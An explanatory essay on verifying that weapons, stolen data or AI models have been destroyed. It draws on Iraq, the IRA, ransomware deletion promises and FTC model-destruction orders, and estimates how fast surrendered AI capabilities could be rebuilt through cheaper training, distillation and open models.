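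In February 2003 Hans Blix, the head of the UN inspection body UNMOVIC, warned the Security Council not to assume that 1,000 tonnes of unaccounted-for Iraqi chemical agent existed, though he could not rule it out. His inspectors had found no stockpile. The American and British governments nevertheless treated the unexplained quantities as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded Iraq in March.

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It found no credible sign that production had resumed. The group thought Iraq had probably destroyed its remaining biological agent too, but lacked the evidence to document this fully. An Iraqi scientist told the group that her team had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 and had never dared to admit it.

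The Iraq Survey Group could search any building and question prisoners, but it still could not account for everything. The New York Times reported in 2014 that American troops had found about 5,000 chemical shells, warheads and bombs in Iraq between 2004 and 2011. They all dated from before 1991, and many had rusted. Iraq had no active weapons programme, but it still had some chemical weapons.

### Why Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors

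The political scientist Gregory Koblentz argues in *Saddam versus the Inspectors* (2018) that Saddam was protecting his regime from coups and assassination. The security services that guarded him had also helped to hide the weapons programmes, so inspectors investigating the concealment wanted to see those services' offices, documents and communications.

His fear was reasonable. In December 1998, just after the inspectors left, American and British aircraft bombed sites belonging to Iraqi security forces. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on those same forces. This is an example of the tradeoff between transparency and security that makes states refuse monitoring.

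The Iraq Survey Group put more weight on Saddam's wish to keep Iran uncertain about his weapons. Both motives probably mattered. Deterring Iran helps explain why he was vague in public, but Koblentz's argument better explains why Iraqi guards blocked access to particular buildings.

Saddam also had little reason to expect a reward for honesty. In 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq complied on weapons. By the time the threat of invasion gave him a strong reason to cooperate, much of the evidence was gone. Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages in December 2002, but most of them repeated earlier declarations and did not fill the gaps in them.

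### The IRA's unpublished inventory

The IRA fought British rule in Northern Ireland for almost three decades and never published a list of its weapons. It dealt instead with the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning, led by a Canadian general, John de Chastelain. To encourage the IRA to hand over its arms, British and Irish law barred the authorities from using them as evidence or testing them forensically. In September 2005, after three smaller acts of disarmament, the commission and two clergymen, the Catholic priest Alec Reid and the Methodist minister Harold Good, watched the IRA put a very large quantity of weapons beyond use.

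The commission made an inventory but kept it confidential. It said it was satisfied that it had seen the IRA's whole arsenal, because the IRA's representative had said so and the quantities were consistent with estimates that the British and Irish security forces had supplied in 2004. Press reports of such estimates mentioned about 1,000 rifles and 2 tonnes of Semtex explosive. The estimates did not rest on informers alone, since Libya had supplied many of the weapons in the 1980s and later gave Britain details of its shipments.

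An estimate can only reveal a shortfall larger than its error. If the IRA had 1,100 rifles when the security forces thought it had 1,000, it could have kept 100 and still matched the estimate. The clergymen could not rule this out, since they could vouch only for what they saw. They were useful because people who distrusted both the IRA and the governments might believe them.

Ian Paisley, who led the largest party in favour of remaining in the United Kingdom, did not. In 2004 he had demanded photographs, which the IRA refused as a humiliation, and he complained that the IRA had approved the witnesses.

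In February 2006 the Independent Monitoring Commission said it had received reports that the IRA had kept some weapons, and that these were more than a few handguns for personal protection. De Chastelain's commission had asked the Irish police, who said they had no intelligence to support this. The monitors later judged that local members had probably kept any such weapons against their leaders' orders, and that the amount was small compared with what the IRA had given up. In 2015 the Northern Irish police and the British security service MI5 assessed that the IRA still existed in a much reduced form and still had access to some weapons.

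De Chastelain's commission was therefore probably wrong that the IRA had given up its whole arsenal, but right that it had given up the means to fight its old campaign. Paisley's party changed its position after watching what the IRA did next. In October 2006 the monitors reported that the IRA had disbanded the units that bought weapons and made bombs. In January 2007 Sinn Féin, the IRA's political wing, agreed to support the police, and in May Paisley formed a government with Sinn Féin without seeing the inventory.

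### Which of these methods would work for chips and weights

Bomb-grade uranium is scarce, and a plant of known size can make only a limited amount. Chips are similar, and manufacturers' sales records could serve the same purpose as the Soviet total of 819 missiles. Inspectors could also copy the South African method by estimating how much computing a data centre could have done.

Inspectors would face the same difficulty with large totals. Suppose a developer has run 100,000 chips for five years, or 6 million chip-months. If inspectors can't explain 7 percent of that work, 420,000 chip-months remain unaccounted for. Fithian estimated that training GPT-6 Astra took 400,000 to 600,000, so the unexplained work could have been enough to train a leading model. Even a perfect accounting would show only which models the developer had trained, not how many copies exist.

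South Africa's production records were convincing because there were thousands of them, and a forger would have had to make them agree with one another and with the uranium in storage. Purchase records and electricity bills could provide similarly convincing evidence about chips. A developer's storage systems may log authorised copies of a model, which would help inspectors find forgotten backups, but not copies made outside those systems.

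Records also have to outlast what they describe. A developer that discovers a dangerous model and deletes it in private will struggle to prove it later, as Iraq did with the weapons it destroyed in secret. If it destroys chips in private, it can at least keep the pieces and let inspectors count them, as UNSCOM counted missile engines. For a model, it would need to have registered a cryptographic fingerprint and invited witnesses before the deletion. It could safely keep the fingerprint and the logs afterwards, because neither would help anyone rebuild the model.

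Access to staff is about as useful for checking model weights as for checking chips, since people know about hidden copies as well as hidden machines. But staff must feel safe enough to talk. South African engineers helped inspectors explain the missing uranium, while an Iraqi scientist was too frightened to reveal that she had got rid of her anthrax. Northern Ireland addressed a similar fear by banning forensic tests on weapons that were handed in. An agreement on AI could likewise give companies and their employees a period in which to hand in forgotten or forbidden copies without punishment.

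South Africa also wanted the world to believe that it had disarmed. Stumpf describes its invitation to inspectors as "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". The same openness would help a state that gives up chips much more than a developer that gives up weights, because inspectors could count the chips.

The rivals in these cases also had to decide how much unexplained material they could accept. Paisley could govern with Sinn Féin although the IRA probably still had some guns, because a few guns could not restart the old campaign. Similarly, a rival worried about the training of new models could ignore a few hundred missing chips. It would have much more reason to worry about a single missing copy of a dangerous model.

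## What became of stolen data and unlawful models that were to be deleted

Disarmament inspectors dealt mostly with physical objects. The best evidence about items that can be copied comes from cases of stolen or unlawfully collected data, because victims and regulators have often demanded that the holder delete the data and have sometimes learned later whether the holder did. Most of these files contained personal records rather than model weights, but they were just as easy to copy, and the holder often had something to gain by keeping them.

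### PowerSchool's video of a deletion

PowerSchool sells software that schools use to keep records on students and staff. On 28 December 2024 it received a demand for 30 bitcoin, then worth about $2.85 million, with a threat to leak data on more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers. According to the charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Matthew D. Lane* (2025), Lane, a student in Massachusetts, had used a contractor's login to copy the data to a server he had leased in Ukraine.

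PowerSchool paid, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would not disclose how much. It held a webinar for customers on 8 January 2025. *Recent notes taken from PowerSchool webinar on 1/8/2025* (2025), which a school district posted, records that the attacker had supplied a video of the deletion, showing "shred", a program that overwrites a file before removing it. The attacker also gave assurances that no other copies existed. Asked why anyone should trust this, PowerSchool answered that reputation was part of the criminals' business. It added that a security firm would keep watching the dark web, a hidden part of the internet where criminals often trade stolen data. In a written notice to customers, PowerSchool said it had "reasonable assurances" that the data was gone.

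The video was weaker evidence than a witnessed shredding. The attacker chose what to film, and a viewer could not tell whether the files on screen were the stolen ones. According to the notes, the stolen data was less than a terabyte, so a spare copy would have fitted on a portable drive.

In May 2025 school districts began to receive new demands, with samples of the same data. *PowerSchool paid a hacker’s extortion demand* (Dissent, 2025) quotes one that gave the state of North Carolina 72 hours to pay 25 bitcoin. Districts in Oregon also reported demands, and *Information and Privacy Commissioner comments on emerging developments regarding PowerSchool cybersecurity incident* (OIPC of Alberta, 2025) describes extortion attempts against several institutions in Alberta. PowerSchool's chief executive conceded that there had always been a risk that the criminals would not delete the data.

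Nobody has publicly established who sent the new demands. PowerSchool said it had learned from the criminals that one member of the group had "gone rogue", according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025), which puts the number of Canadians affected at about 5.2 million. The report also mentions a deletion video in its account of the company's talks with the group. This may be the January video. If the group made a second one after the May demands, it undermined the first, because the group could delete the data again only if a copy had survived.

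Lane had used a similar story before. In spring 2024 he tried to extort $200,000 from a telecommunications company over data that someone had stolen in 2022. The company replied that someone using the same account had earlier told it not to pay, because several copies were circulating. Lane answered that a member of the group had split off with the data, that the group had since dealt with him, and that it now had the only copy. The company could not check either statement, and Lane said there was only one copy while he was seeking payment to delete it.

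In October 2025 a court sentenced Lane to four years in prison and ordered him to pay about $14.1 million in restitution. CyberScoop's *PowerSchool hacker sentenced to 4 years in prison* reports that about $3 million in criminal proceeds was still missing. Copies of the stolen data may also be unaccounted for. As of November 2025, the Ontario commissioner knew of no evidence that anyone had published or sold the data, but advised schools to assume that the thieves might still use it.

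### Why a thief might keep the bargain

PowerSchool's answer about reputation had some merit. A group that extorts one company after another makes each victim the same promise to delete stolen data, and future victims will not pay if earlier ones got nothing for their money. Deleting a file takes the group almost no effort. A group that plans to continue extorting companies may therefore have a better reason to keep its word than one that needs money only once.

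But the victim usually pays for two promises, that the group will not publish the data and that it will delete it. Other victims can see when a group publishes data, but they cannot see a copy that it stores. Suppose a group earns $5 million a year from ransoms, and would lose $1 million of that if victims learned it had broken its word. It could sell a stolen file quietly for $50,000. Publishing the file would cost far more than it brings in. If the group only keeps the file for a later sale, and there is a 1 percent chance that anyone finds out, the expected loss is:

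$1,000,000 × 1% = $10,000

The group is better off keeping the file than deleting it. Its reputation gives it a good reason not to publish the data, but a much weaker reason to delete it. The lack of a public leak in the PowerSchool case is consistent with this, but also with a group that was waiting to publish.

Reputation also matters less to a group that is about to close, as Change Healthcare found in 2024. The company, part of UnitedHealth Group, processes medical claims for much of the American health system. That February, attackers who used the services of a group called BlackCat, or ALPHV, stole its data and encrypted its systems. UnitedHealth paid $22 million in bitcoin, as its chief executive, Andrew Witty, confirmed to Congress in May.

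BlackCat's operators supplied the software and the payment system, while partners called affiliates broke into victims' networks and took a share of the ransom. Soon after UnitedHealth paid, an affiliate complained on a criminal forum that the operators had kept all the money, and said it still had 4 terabytes of the stolen data. The operators disappeared after putting up a fake notice that police had seized their website.

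In April a second group, RansomHub, announced that it had the data and demanded another payment. It posted screenshots, some containing patients' medical information. UnitedHealth later said about 192.7 million people were affected, more than half the US population.

Once the operators had decided to disappear with $22 million, they no longer needed a good reputation. The affiliate had been paid nothing, so it had no reason to honour the operators' deal. Even if the operators had sincerely promised to delete the data, they could not have guaranteed the deletion of a copy on the affiliate's machines.

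### What police found on LockBit's servers

LockBit was a larger franchise that lasted longer and worked hard on its public image. The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) estimates in its indictment of LockBit's alleged leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, that the group attacked at least 2,500 victims between 2019 and 2024 and took at least $500 million in ransoms. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that LockBit routinely charged victims twice, once for a key to unlock their computers and once for a promise to delete the stolen data.

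In February 2024 British police and their partners took control of the servers of LockBit, a ransomware group. The National Crime Agency's *NCA leads international investigation targeting world’s most harmful ransomware group* reported that some of the data on them belonged to victims who had paid a ransom. LockBit had not deleted that data, even though it was a good candidate to do so if reputation could make a criminal group delete what it had stolen.

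Krebs reports that the Justice Department held that LockBit never deleted its victims' data. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, published in May 2024, makes the milder and safer claim that the group "did not routinely delete" data after payment. Neither agency appears to have published how many paying victims' files were on the servers, or how many were absent.

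LockBit also protected its image by lying. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, the group apologised, gave the hospital a free decryption key and said it had expelled the attacker. The National Crime Agency found that the affiliate had stayed and built 127 more attacks. The false apology did LockBit less harm than losing a productive partner would have, and outsiders could not detect the lie until police had the group's records.

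LockBit's business shrank after the records came out. The agency reported that the group's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 percent, and an American prosecutor said its brand had been "seriously tarnished". Victims' distrust may have contributed, but police had also seized the group's servers and identified its alleged leader, so the fall does not show how much the broken promises hurt its business.

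Coveware, a firm that negotiates with extortionists for victims, warned in 2020 about promises to delete stolen data. It reported that some groups had demanded a second payment for the same data, others had published the data of victims who had paid, and one had shown fake files as proof of deletion. Victims seem to have heeded such warnings, as Coveware found that only 19 percent of those whose data had been stolen but not encrypted paid a ransom in the third quarter of 2025.

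### The certificates that Facebook accepted

Criminals are unusually dishonest, but Facebook also had trouble with data holders it could name and sue. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, collected data through a personality quiz on Facebook. About 300,000 people installed the quiz, but it collected data from up to 87 million profiles because Facebook then let apps read information about users' friends. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked for American campaigns.

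The Guardian reported on the arrangement in December 2015. Facebook told Kogan and the consultancy to delete the data, and both eventually certified in writing that they had. Facebook did not inspect their computers. Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the consultancy who had also been asked to delete the data, later said that he had only needed to fill in a form and that nobody had checked.

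In March 2018 the New York Times and the Observer reported that copies had survived, and the Times had seen some of the raw data. Cambridge Analytica maintained that it had deleted everything. Facebook then sent forensic auditors to the company's London office, more than two years after first asking for the deletion. They withdrew within hours at the request of Britain's data protection regulator, which was preparing its own search.

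Most of the penalties fell on Facebook, which had accepted the certificates. In July 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, for a range of privacy failings. It paid another $100 million to settle a claim by the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had misled investors. For about two years it had told them that misuse of its users' data was a possibility when it knew the data had already been misused. Cambridge Analytica went out of business in May 2018. A British court fined its parent company £15,000 the next year in a separate dispute over an American's request to see his data.

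This ordering of penalties gives a verifier an incentive to check, but gives the holder little reason to tell the truth, especially if the holder can shut down before anyone punishes it. It took journalists and a former employee to show that copies had survived.

Kogan had used Cambridge Analytica's Facebook data to train an algorithm that predicted people's personalities, and the company received the resulting scores for about 30 million Americans. Someone could have deleted every original profile and still kept the scores and the algorithm. In 2019 the FTC therefore ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the Facebook data and any algorithms or equations that came from it.

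### Holders who never got round to deleting

A holder may keep a copy of data without having a motive to do so. Prairie Spirit, a school division in Saskatchewan, began cancelling its PowerSchool subscription in January 2022. Harder reports in *Ransom paid to hackers over Sask. school data is ‘no guarantee’* that the contract required PowerSchool to destroy the division's data and confirm this within five days of the request. Two years later, the division asked why it had received no confirmation. PowerSchool replied in March 2024 that it had "decommissioned" the server, but did not say directly when it would purge the data.

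The data had not been deleted when Lane broke in, and he took 28,635 student records and 4,130 teacher records from the division, including duplicates. The province's privacy commissioner named the failure to purge the data as one of two root causes of the breach, and PowerSchool conceded that decommissioning had taken too long. The division had a contractual right to audit PowerSchool but never used it.

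Amazon had a similar problem with Alexa, a voice assistant it still ran. In 2023 it agreed to pay $25 million to settle US charges over Alexa's recordings of children. According to the government's complaint, when parents asked Amazon to delete recordings, the company sometimes kept written transcripts in other databases. In both cases, a copy could have survived even if the company had been honest about its intentions.

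This kind of failure is the easiest for an AI developer to fix. An inventory of storage systems and an outside audit would probably have found the Prairie Spirit server, since the company had no reason to hide it.

### Orders to destroy models

Since the Cambridge Analytica case, the FTC has ordered several other companies to destroy models because of how they obtained the data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with orders that make a fraudster give up profits. The idea is that a company should not keep what it learned from unlawful data after deleting the data itself.

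| Company | Year | Data behind the order | Fine |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Everalbum | 2021 | Photos from a storage app, used to develop face recognition | None |
| WW International, formerly Weight Watchers | 2022 | Records of children under 13 who used a weight-loss app | $1.5 million |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Images of shoppers from face recognition in its pharmacies | None |

Everalbum promised users that it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts, but it kept the photos indefinitely. The FTC's order gave it 30 days to delete those photos and 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' face data.

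As proof, the company had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had destroyed them. The orders against WW International and Rite Aid relied on sworn statements too. Rite Aid also had to tell outside firms that had received the images to delete them and anything derived from them.

The FTC can check more than this, because its orders let it demand further sworn reports and documents and interview employees who agree to talk. A company that breaks an order faces fines of more than $50,000 per violation. Rite Aid must also have an outside assessor regularly review its information security, though the assessor would not necessarily look for a forbidden model.

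No public record appears to show that FTC staff searched a company's servers after one of these orders to confirm that the company had deleted the model. They may have asked questions in private, but the published procedure relies on an officer's oath and on the chance that an employee will contradict it. The oath adds legal liability, as any required act of surrender can, and it probably works well on a company with lawyers, a brand to protect and little need for the old model.

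Everalbum may have already replaced the face recognition model it was ordered to destroy. By the time of the order, it had closed its photo app and renamed itself Paravision, and it said it had released a new model that used none of the app users' photos. A company whose business still depended on the forbidden model would have a much stronger motive to keep a copy.

Someone also has to decide which models a destruction order covers. Engineers may have used an old model to label data for a new one, or started training the new one from the old one's weights. The company knows this history far better than the regulator does, and under these orders the company itself traces which models were built from the old one.

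In a case about AI training data, a judge gave preliminary approval in September 2025 to a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic agreed to destroy the downloaded files and the copies it had made from them, but the settlement did not require it to destroy any model.

### The Guardian's computers

On 20 July 2013, Guardian staff used angle grinders and drills to destroy several computers in the basement of the newspaper's London office. The computers had held secret documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had given to journalists. Two technicians from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, watched and took notes. They had advised on which components to destroy, including some besides the hard drives.

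The physical surrender was thorough. The verifier attended, knew what to look for and saw the parts in pieces. But the newspaper's editor, Alan Rusbridger, had already told officials that copies existed in the United States and Brazil, and neither side believed that the destruction would eliminate every copy of the documents.

The British government still got rid of one copy, which was kept in a building it feared foreign spies could penetrate. It could also show its ministers and American allies that it had acted. The Guardian avoided legal action that could have stopped its reporting from London, and it did not have to give the state documents that investigators could have used against its source. It continued to publish from New York.

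Less than a month after the government watched the destruction of one set of files, police at Heathrow airport stopped David Miranda, the partner of the journalist Glenn Greenwald, who was carrying another set, encrypted, from Berlin to Brazil. A British official told a court that these files included about 58,000 highly classified British intelligence documents.

This case is unusual because the Guardian was open about the other copies. A verifier that knows other copies exist can decide how useful it is to destroy one, and the government judged that reducing the risk of theft in London justified the effort. PowerSchool paid for something similar, the removal of at most one copy, but told its customers that the data was gone.

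### How often holders keep copies

These cases came to light because something went wrong, so they do not show that holders nearly always keep copies. When a thief deletes the data and never contacts the victim again, journalists have nothing to report, and the victim cannot tell that the thief kept the promise.

Publicly known cases don't show how often holders break promises to delete something, because nobody knows what share of broken promises becomes public. Suppose 1,000 holders promise to delete something, and the public later learns of 20 who did not. If half of all broken promises become public, 40 holders broke theirs, or 4 percent. If one in 40 becomes public, 800 did, or 80 percent.

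The reported cases are also biased in the other direction. They must understate the number of broken promises, because a hidden copy that its holder never uses goes unreported. They also can't provide the number of kept promises for comparison.

LockBit is the most useful exception, because police found the copies by seizing the group's servers rather than waiting for a leak. If investigators published how many victims had paid for deletion and how many of those victims' files were still on the servers, readers could calculate how often LockBit failed to delete data. That rate would be a minimum, since affiliates could have stored copies elsewhere, and it would be weak evidence about groups with different habits.

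The rate would also differ for an AI developer. A listed company with thousands of employees has more to lose from lying under oath than an anonymous extortionist does, and more people who might expose the lie. But it also has more backups to overlook, and a leading model may be worth far more to it than students' addresses are to a thief.

A verifier would mainly use the missing rate to set its initial suspicion that a holder has kept a copy. That suspicion could reasonably be low for a company that has already replaced the model and high for a group that sells stolen data. Neither the holder's own video of a deletion nor a witnessed deletion should change it. The Ontario commissioner took much the same position, telling schools not to rely on a thief's promises unless they had clear evidence that the data was gone.

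## How quickly a surrendered capability can be rebuilt

A developer that deletes every copy of a model may still be able to build another, so the surrender lasts only as long as rebuilding takes. Some scholars think a world without nuclear weapons could stay that way for a long time, because the people who knew how to make them would be gone. Most of the evidence suggests that rebuilding an AI model would take months or a few years.

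### Skill that nobody wrote down

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that the nuclear bomb could to some extent be uninvented, even though its physics is in textbooks. Building a bomb also takes tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. It passes from person to person through practice. If designers stop working and train no successors, their skill dies with them, and later generations would have to reinvent the bomb instead of copying it.

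The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos shows how much of the work of building a bomb was missing from the written physics. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought in 1942 that about six theorists could probably solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

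Copying the atomic bomb was slow too. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Mackenzie and Spinardi write in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet scientists still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American project. But the Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so missing skills explain only part of the four years.

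An American experiment in the 1960s is evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, asked three young physicists who knew nothing about bombs to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design in about three years. But they never had to build it, so the experiment did not test the workshop skills that matter most to the argument.

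MacKenzie compares tacit knowledge to friction, because it slows rebuilding without preventing it. After a long enough break, perhaps two generations, rebuilding might take so long that foreign intelligence agencies would notice the effort before it succeeded.

### Why AI developers have less to forget

AI engineers also have tacit skills, such as recognising when a training run is going wrong or guessing which experiments are worth the computing time. But much more of their work ends up in code. Someone with a drawing of a bomb core still has to machine the metal, whereas running a saved training program repeats every choice the engineers made, including settings they can't explain.

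MacKenzie gives three reasons not to exaggerate how much lost skill would delay a new bomb, and all of them apply more strongly to AI. First, people work on a task with more confidence when they know it is possible, and everyone knows that today's leading models are possible. Second, useful skills survive in related fields. Reactor designers know much that would help them build bombs, and many companies train AI models by similar methods and hire one another's staff. Third, earlier programmes may have made the work harder than necessary. That is still uncertain for bombs, but newer AI developers have repeatedly matched the performance of older models with far less computing power.

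A ban on large training runs might still erode some skill, as a ban on nuclear tests can. The United States stopped testing for three years from 1958, and former staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people at the laboratories came to trust their computer models too much. A later test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. AI engineers who had trained only small models might make similar mistakes with large ones. But they would discover them sooner, because they can test a model by running it.

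The break would also have to be long. An AI pause of five or ten years is much shorter than two generations, and engineers would stay in practice if they could still run models and train small ones. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that lasting disarmament means dismantling a whole system of materials, skills and institutions. For an AI developer, that would mean breaking up the training team and destroying its code and data along with the weights. A developer that kept a weaker model able to write training code would also keep some of the team's skill.

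### Retraining for less

A developer that gives up a model but keeps its people, code and data can train the model again. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year as methods and data improve, though estimates of how quickly it falls differ widely.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three roughly similar estimates of how quickly the computation needed to reach a given capability falls. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that it halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Amodei guessed fourfold a year in 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues calculated threefold. Another estimate is about sixfold, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold.

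The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure MIRI starts from is based on models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. MIRI looked at models from 2023 to 2025, included the later stages of training, and fitted a trend line to the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation. This is closer to the situation of someone rebuilding a known capability. But it may overstate the savings, because developers may have tuned newer models to the tests, and some newer models use more computation per answer in exchange for less training.

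Take a model that needed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the requirement falls threefold a year, then after two years it is:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 16-fold a year it is:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 16² ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose a cheat has a hidden site with 10,000 H100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that governments would probably find it hard to detect anything smaller, and that active concealment might let larger sites escape too. At the speed assumed earlier for each chip, the site would take about 19 months to repeat the original training run. The table shows how that time changes after two years. Its last column gives the time until an equally capable model fits under the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's proposed agreement.

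| Yearly fall in computation | FLOP needed after two years | Time on 10,000 H100s | Years until it fits under 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3-fold | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 65 days | 5.7 |
| 6-fold | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 16 days | 3.5 |
| 16-fold | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 2 days | 2.2 |
| 60-fold | 1.4 × 10²³ | 4 hours | 1.5 |

These times cover only the final run. A real project would also need months of preparation and some failed attempts, so in the bottom rows computation would no longer be the main cause of delay. Even at the slowest rate, a fixed ceiling on training would eventually permit the model it was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on training methods as well as the size of training runs. That would slow the fall in these times, but inspectors would find it much harder to check what researchers are thinking about than to count chips.

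Comparing only two models can give a misleading picture of how quickly the computation needed for a capability falls. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and scored 147.4 on Epoch's capabilities index. Kimi K2.5, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026, scored 148.2 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 86 times less computation in under seven months, a faster drop than even MIRI's highest estimate. But Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150 a month after Grok 4, is just as speculative but is only about an eighth of Grok 4's computation, so Grok 4 probably used much more than it needed.

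Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that changing some statistical assumptions could shift some estimates almost tenfold. It also suggests that most of the compute savings may come from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, a developer that deletes its model weights but keeps its data still has the more valuable part of what it learned.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

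Some of that better data comes from other models. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The developer needs the answers but not the strong model's weights.

This can be very cheap. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published several small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger R1. One had 32 billion parameters. If each example was 4,000 tokens long, the set contained 3.2 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six calculations for each parameter and token, so one pass through the examples needs:

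6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 3.2 × 10⁹ ≈ 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 6,000 times as much as one training pass for the small model. Several passes would still take less than 10²² FLOP, the level at which MIRI's training limits begin to require approval. The small model acquired much of R1's skill at mathematics and programming, though it did not match R1 at everything, and DeepSeek started from an open model that another company had already trained.

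Because of distillation, a verifier has to worry about saved copies of a model's answers as well as its weights. At about four bytes per token, those 3.2 billion tokens take up about 13 gigabytes, while a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes. A developer could delete the weights, pass every inspection of its servers, and keep the answers on a memory stick. Its customers may have saved answers too. A thorough surrender would have to include all these answers, although a hidden file of them is at least as hard to find as the weights.

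Deleting the strong model would still have some effect. Nobody could ask it new questions, so anyone who wanted to copy it would have to work from the answers they had saved.

### Open models that anyone can download

A developer that has given up a model may not need to rebuild it, because other companies publish the weights of models almost as good. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) uses a different index and calculates that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a version of GPT-5 released 3.4 months earlier.

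The real lag may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones that developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would put the lag closer to eight months. The lag also varies by capability and over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that open models needed more than a year to match GPT-4, but that the first really capable open reasoning model appeared only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, though it did not fully catch up.

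If one developer deletes its best model and the agreement binds nobody else, the world is without that capability for perhaps four to eight months. After that, anyone, including the developer, can download a similar model. For countries, Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that an agreement binding only the United States and China might last a couple of years.

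Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working exploits for about $1,000 each. If a closed developer gave up this ability now, its rivals could still get it for free from an open model.

All these lags come from a period when closed companies kept releasing better models, which others could distil and learn from. If those companies stopped, open developers would lose that help and might progress more slowly. An agreement could also forbid new open releases, but it could not recall the models that people have already downloaded. The capabilities of the best of those models would therefore remain available after any surrender.

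### What Iran's breakout time measured

Breakout time, which would be short under MIRI's agreement, is a measure from arms control. In Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement with six world powers, it meant the time Iran would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. American officials had estimated this at two to three months, and the agreement aimed to extend it to at least a year.

Negotiators could calculate it because enrichment takes a known amount of work. Starting from natural uranium, one bomb needs roughly 5,000 of the units in which engineers measure that work. The agreement left Iran with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges enriching uranium, each of which can do about one unit a year:

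5,000 units ÷ 5,060 units per year ≈ 1 year

Iran also had to reduce its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10 tonnes to 300 kilograms, because partly enriched uranium would have given it a head start. The limits were meant to give other countries enough time to respond if inspectors saw Iran break them.

Iran put most of its surplus centrifuges into storage monitored by inspectors, so it had paused their use without giving them up. The United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran later exceeded the limits, and by 2022 American officials were saying that the breakout time was a matter of weeks.

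### Sizing an AI pause by breakout time

An essay published online in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, proposes the same approach for AI. It argues that the limit should depend on how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to reach the dangerous level from what the agreement permits. Freezing AI just below that level might let a cheat reach it before anyone noticed. Strong models help engineers build the next ones, so the last fifth of the way would go faster than the fifth before it.

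The author would count AI as dangerous if it could improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. The breakout time should be at least two to three years. One year would be enough for governments to respond, but the estimate could easily be wrong. If the actual time were a third of the estimate, a three-year target would still leave one year, while a one-year target would leave only four months. To reach the target, states might have to destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. They could also permit stronger models and fewer chips, or weaker models and more chips. If a more efficient training method leaked, they would lower the limit again.

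Measuring a surrender by how long the capability would take to rebuild is sensible, because it gives negotiators a goal even when rebuilding is certain to be possible. Specific estimates of that time are harder to defend than the choice of measure.

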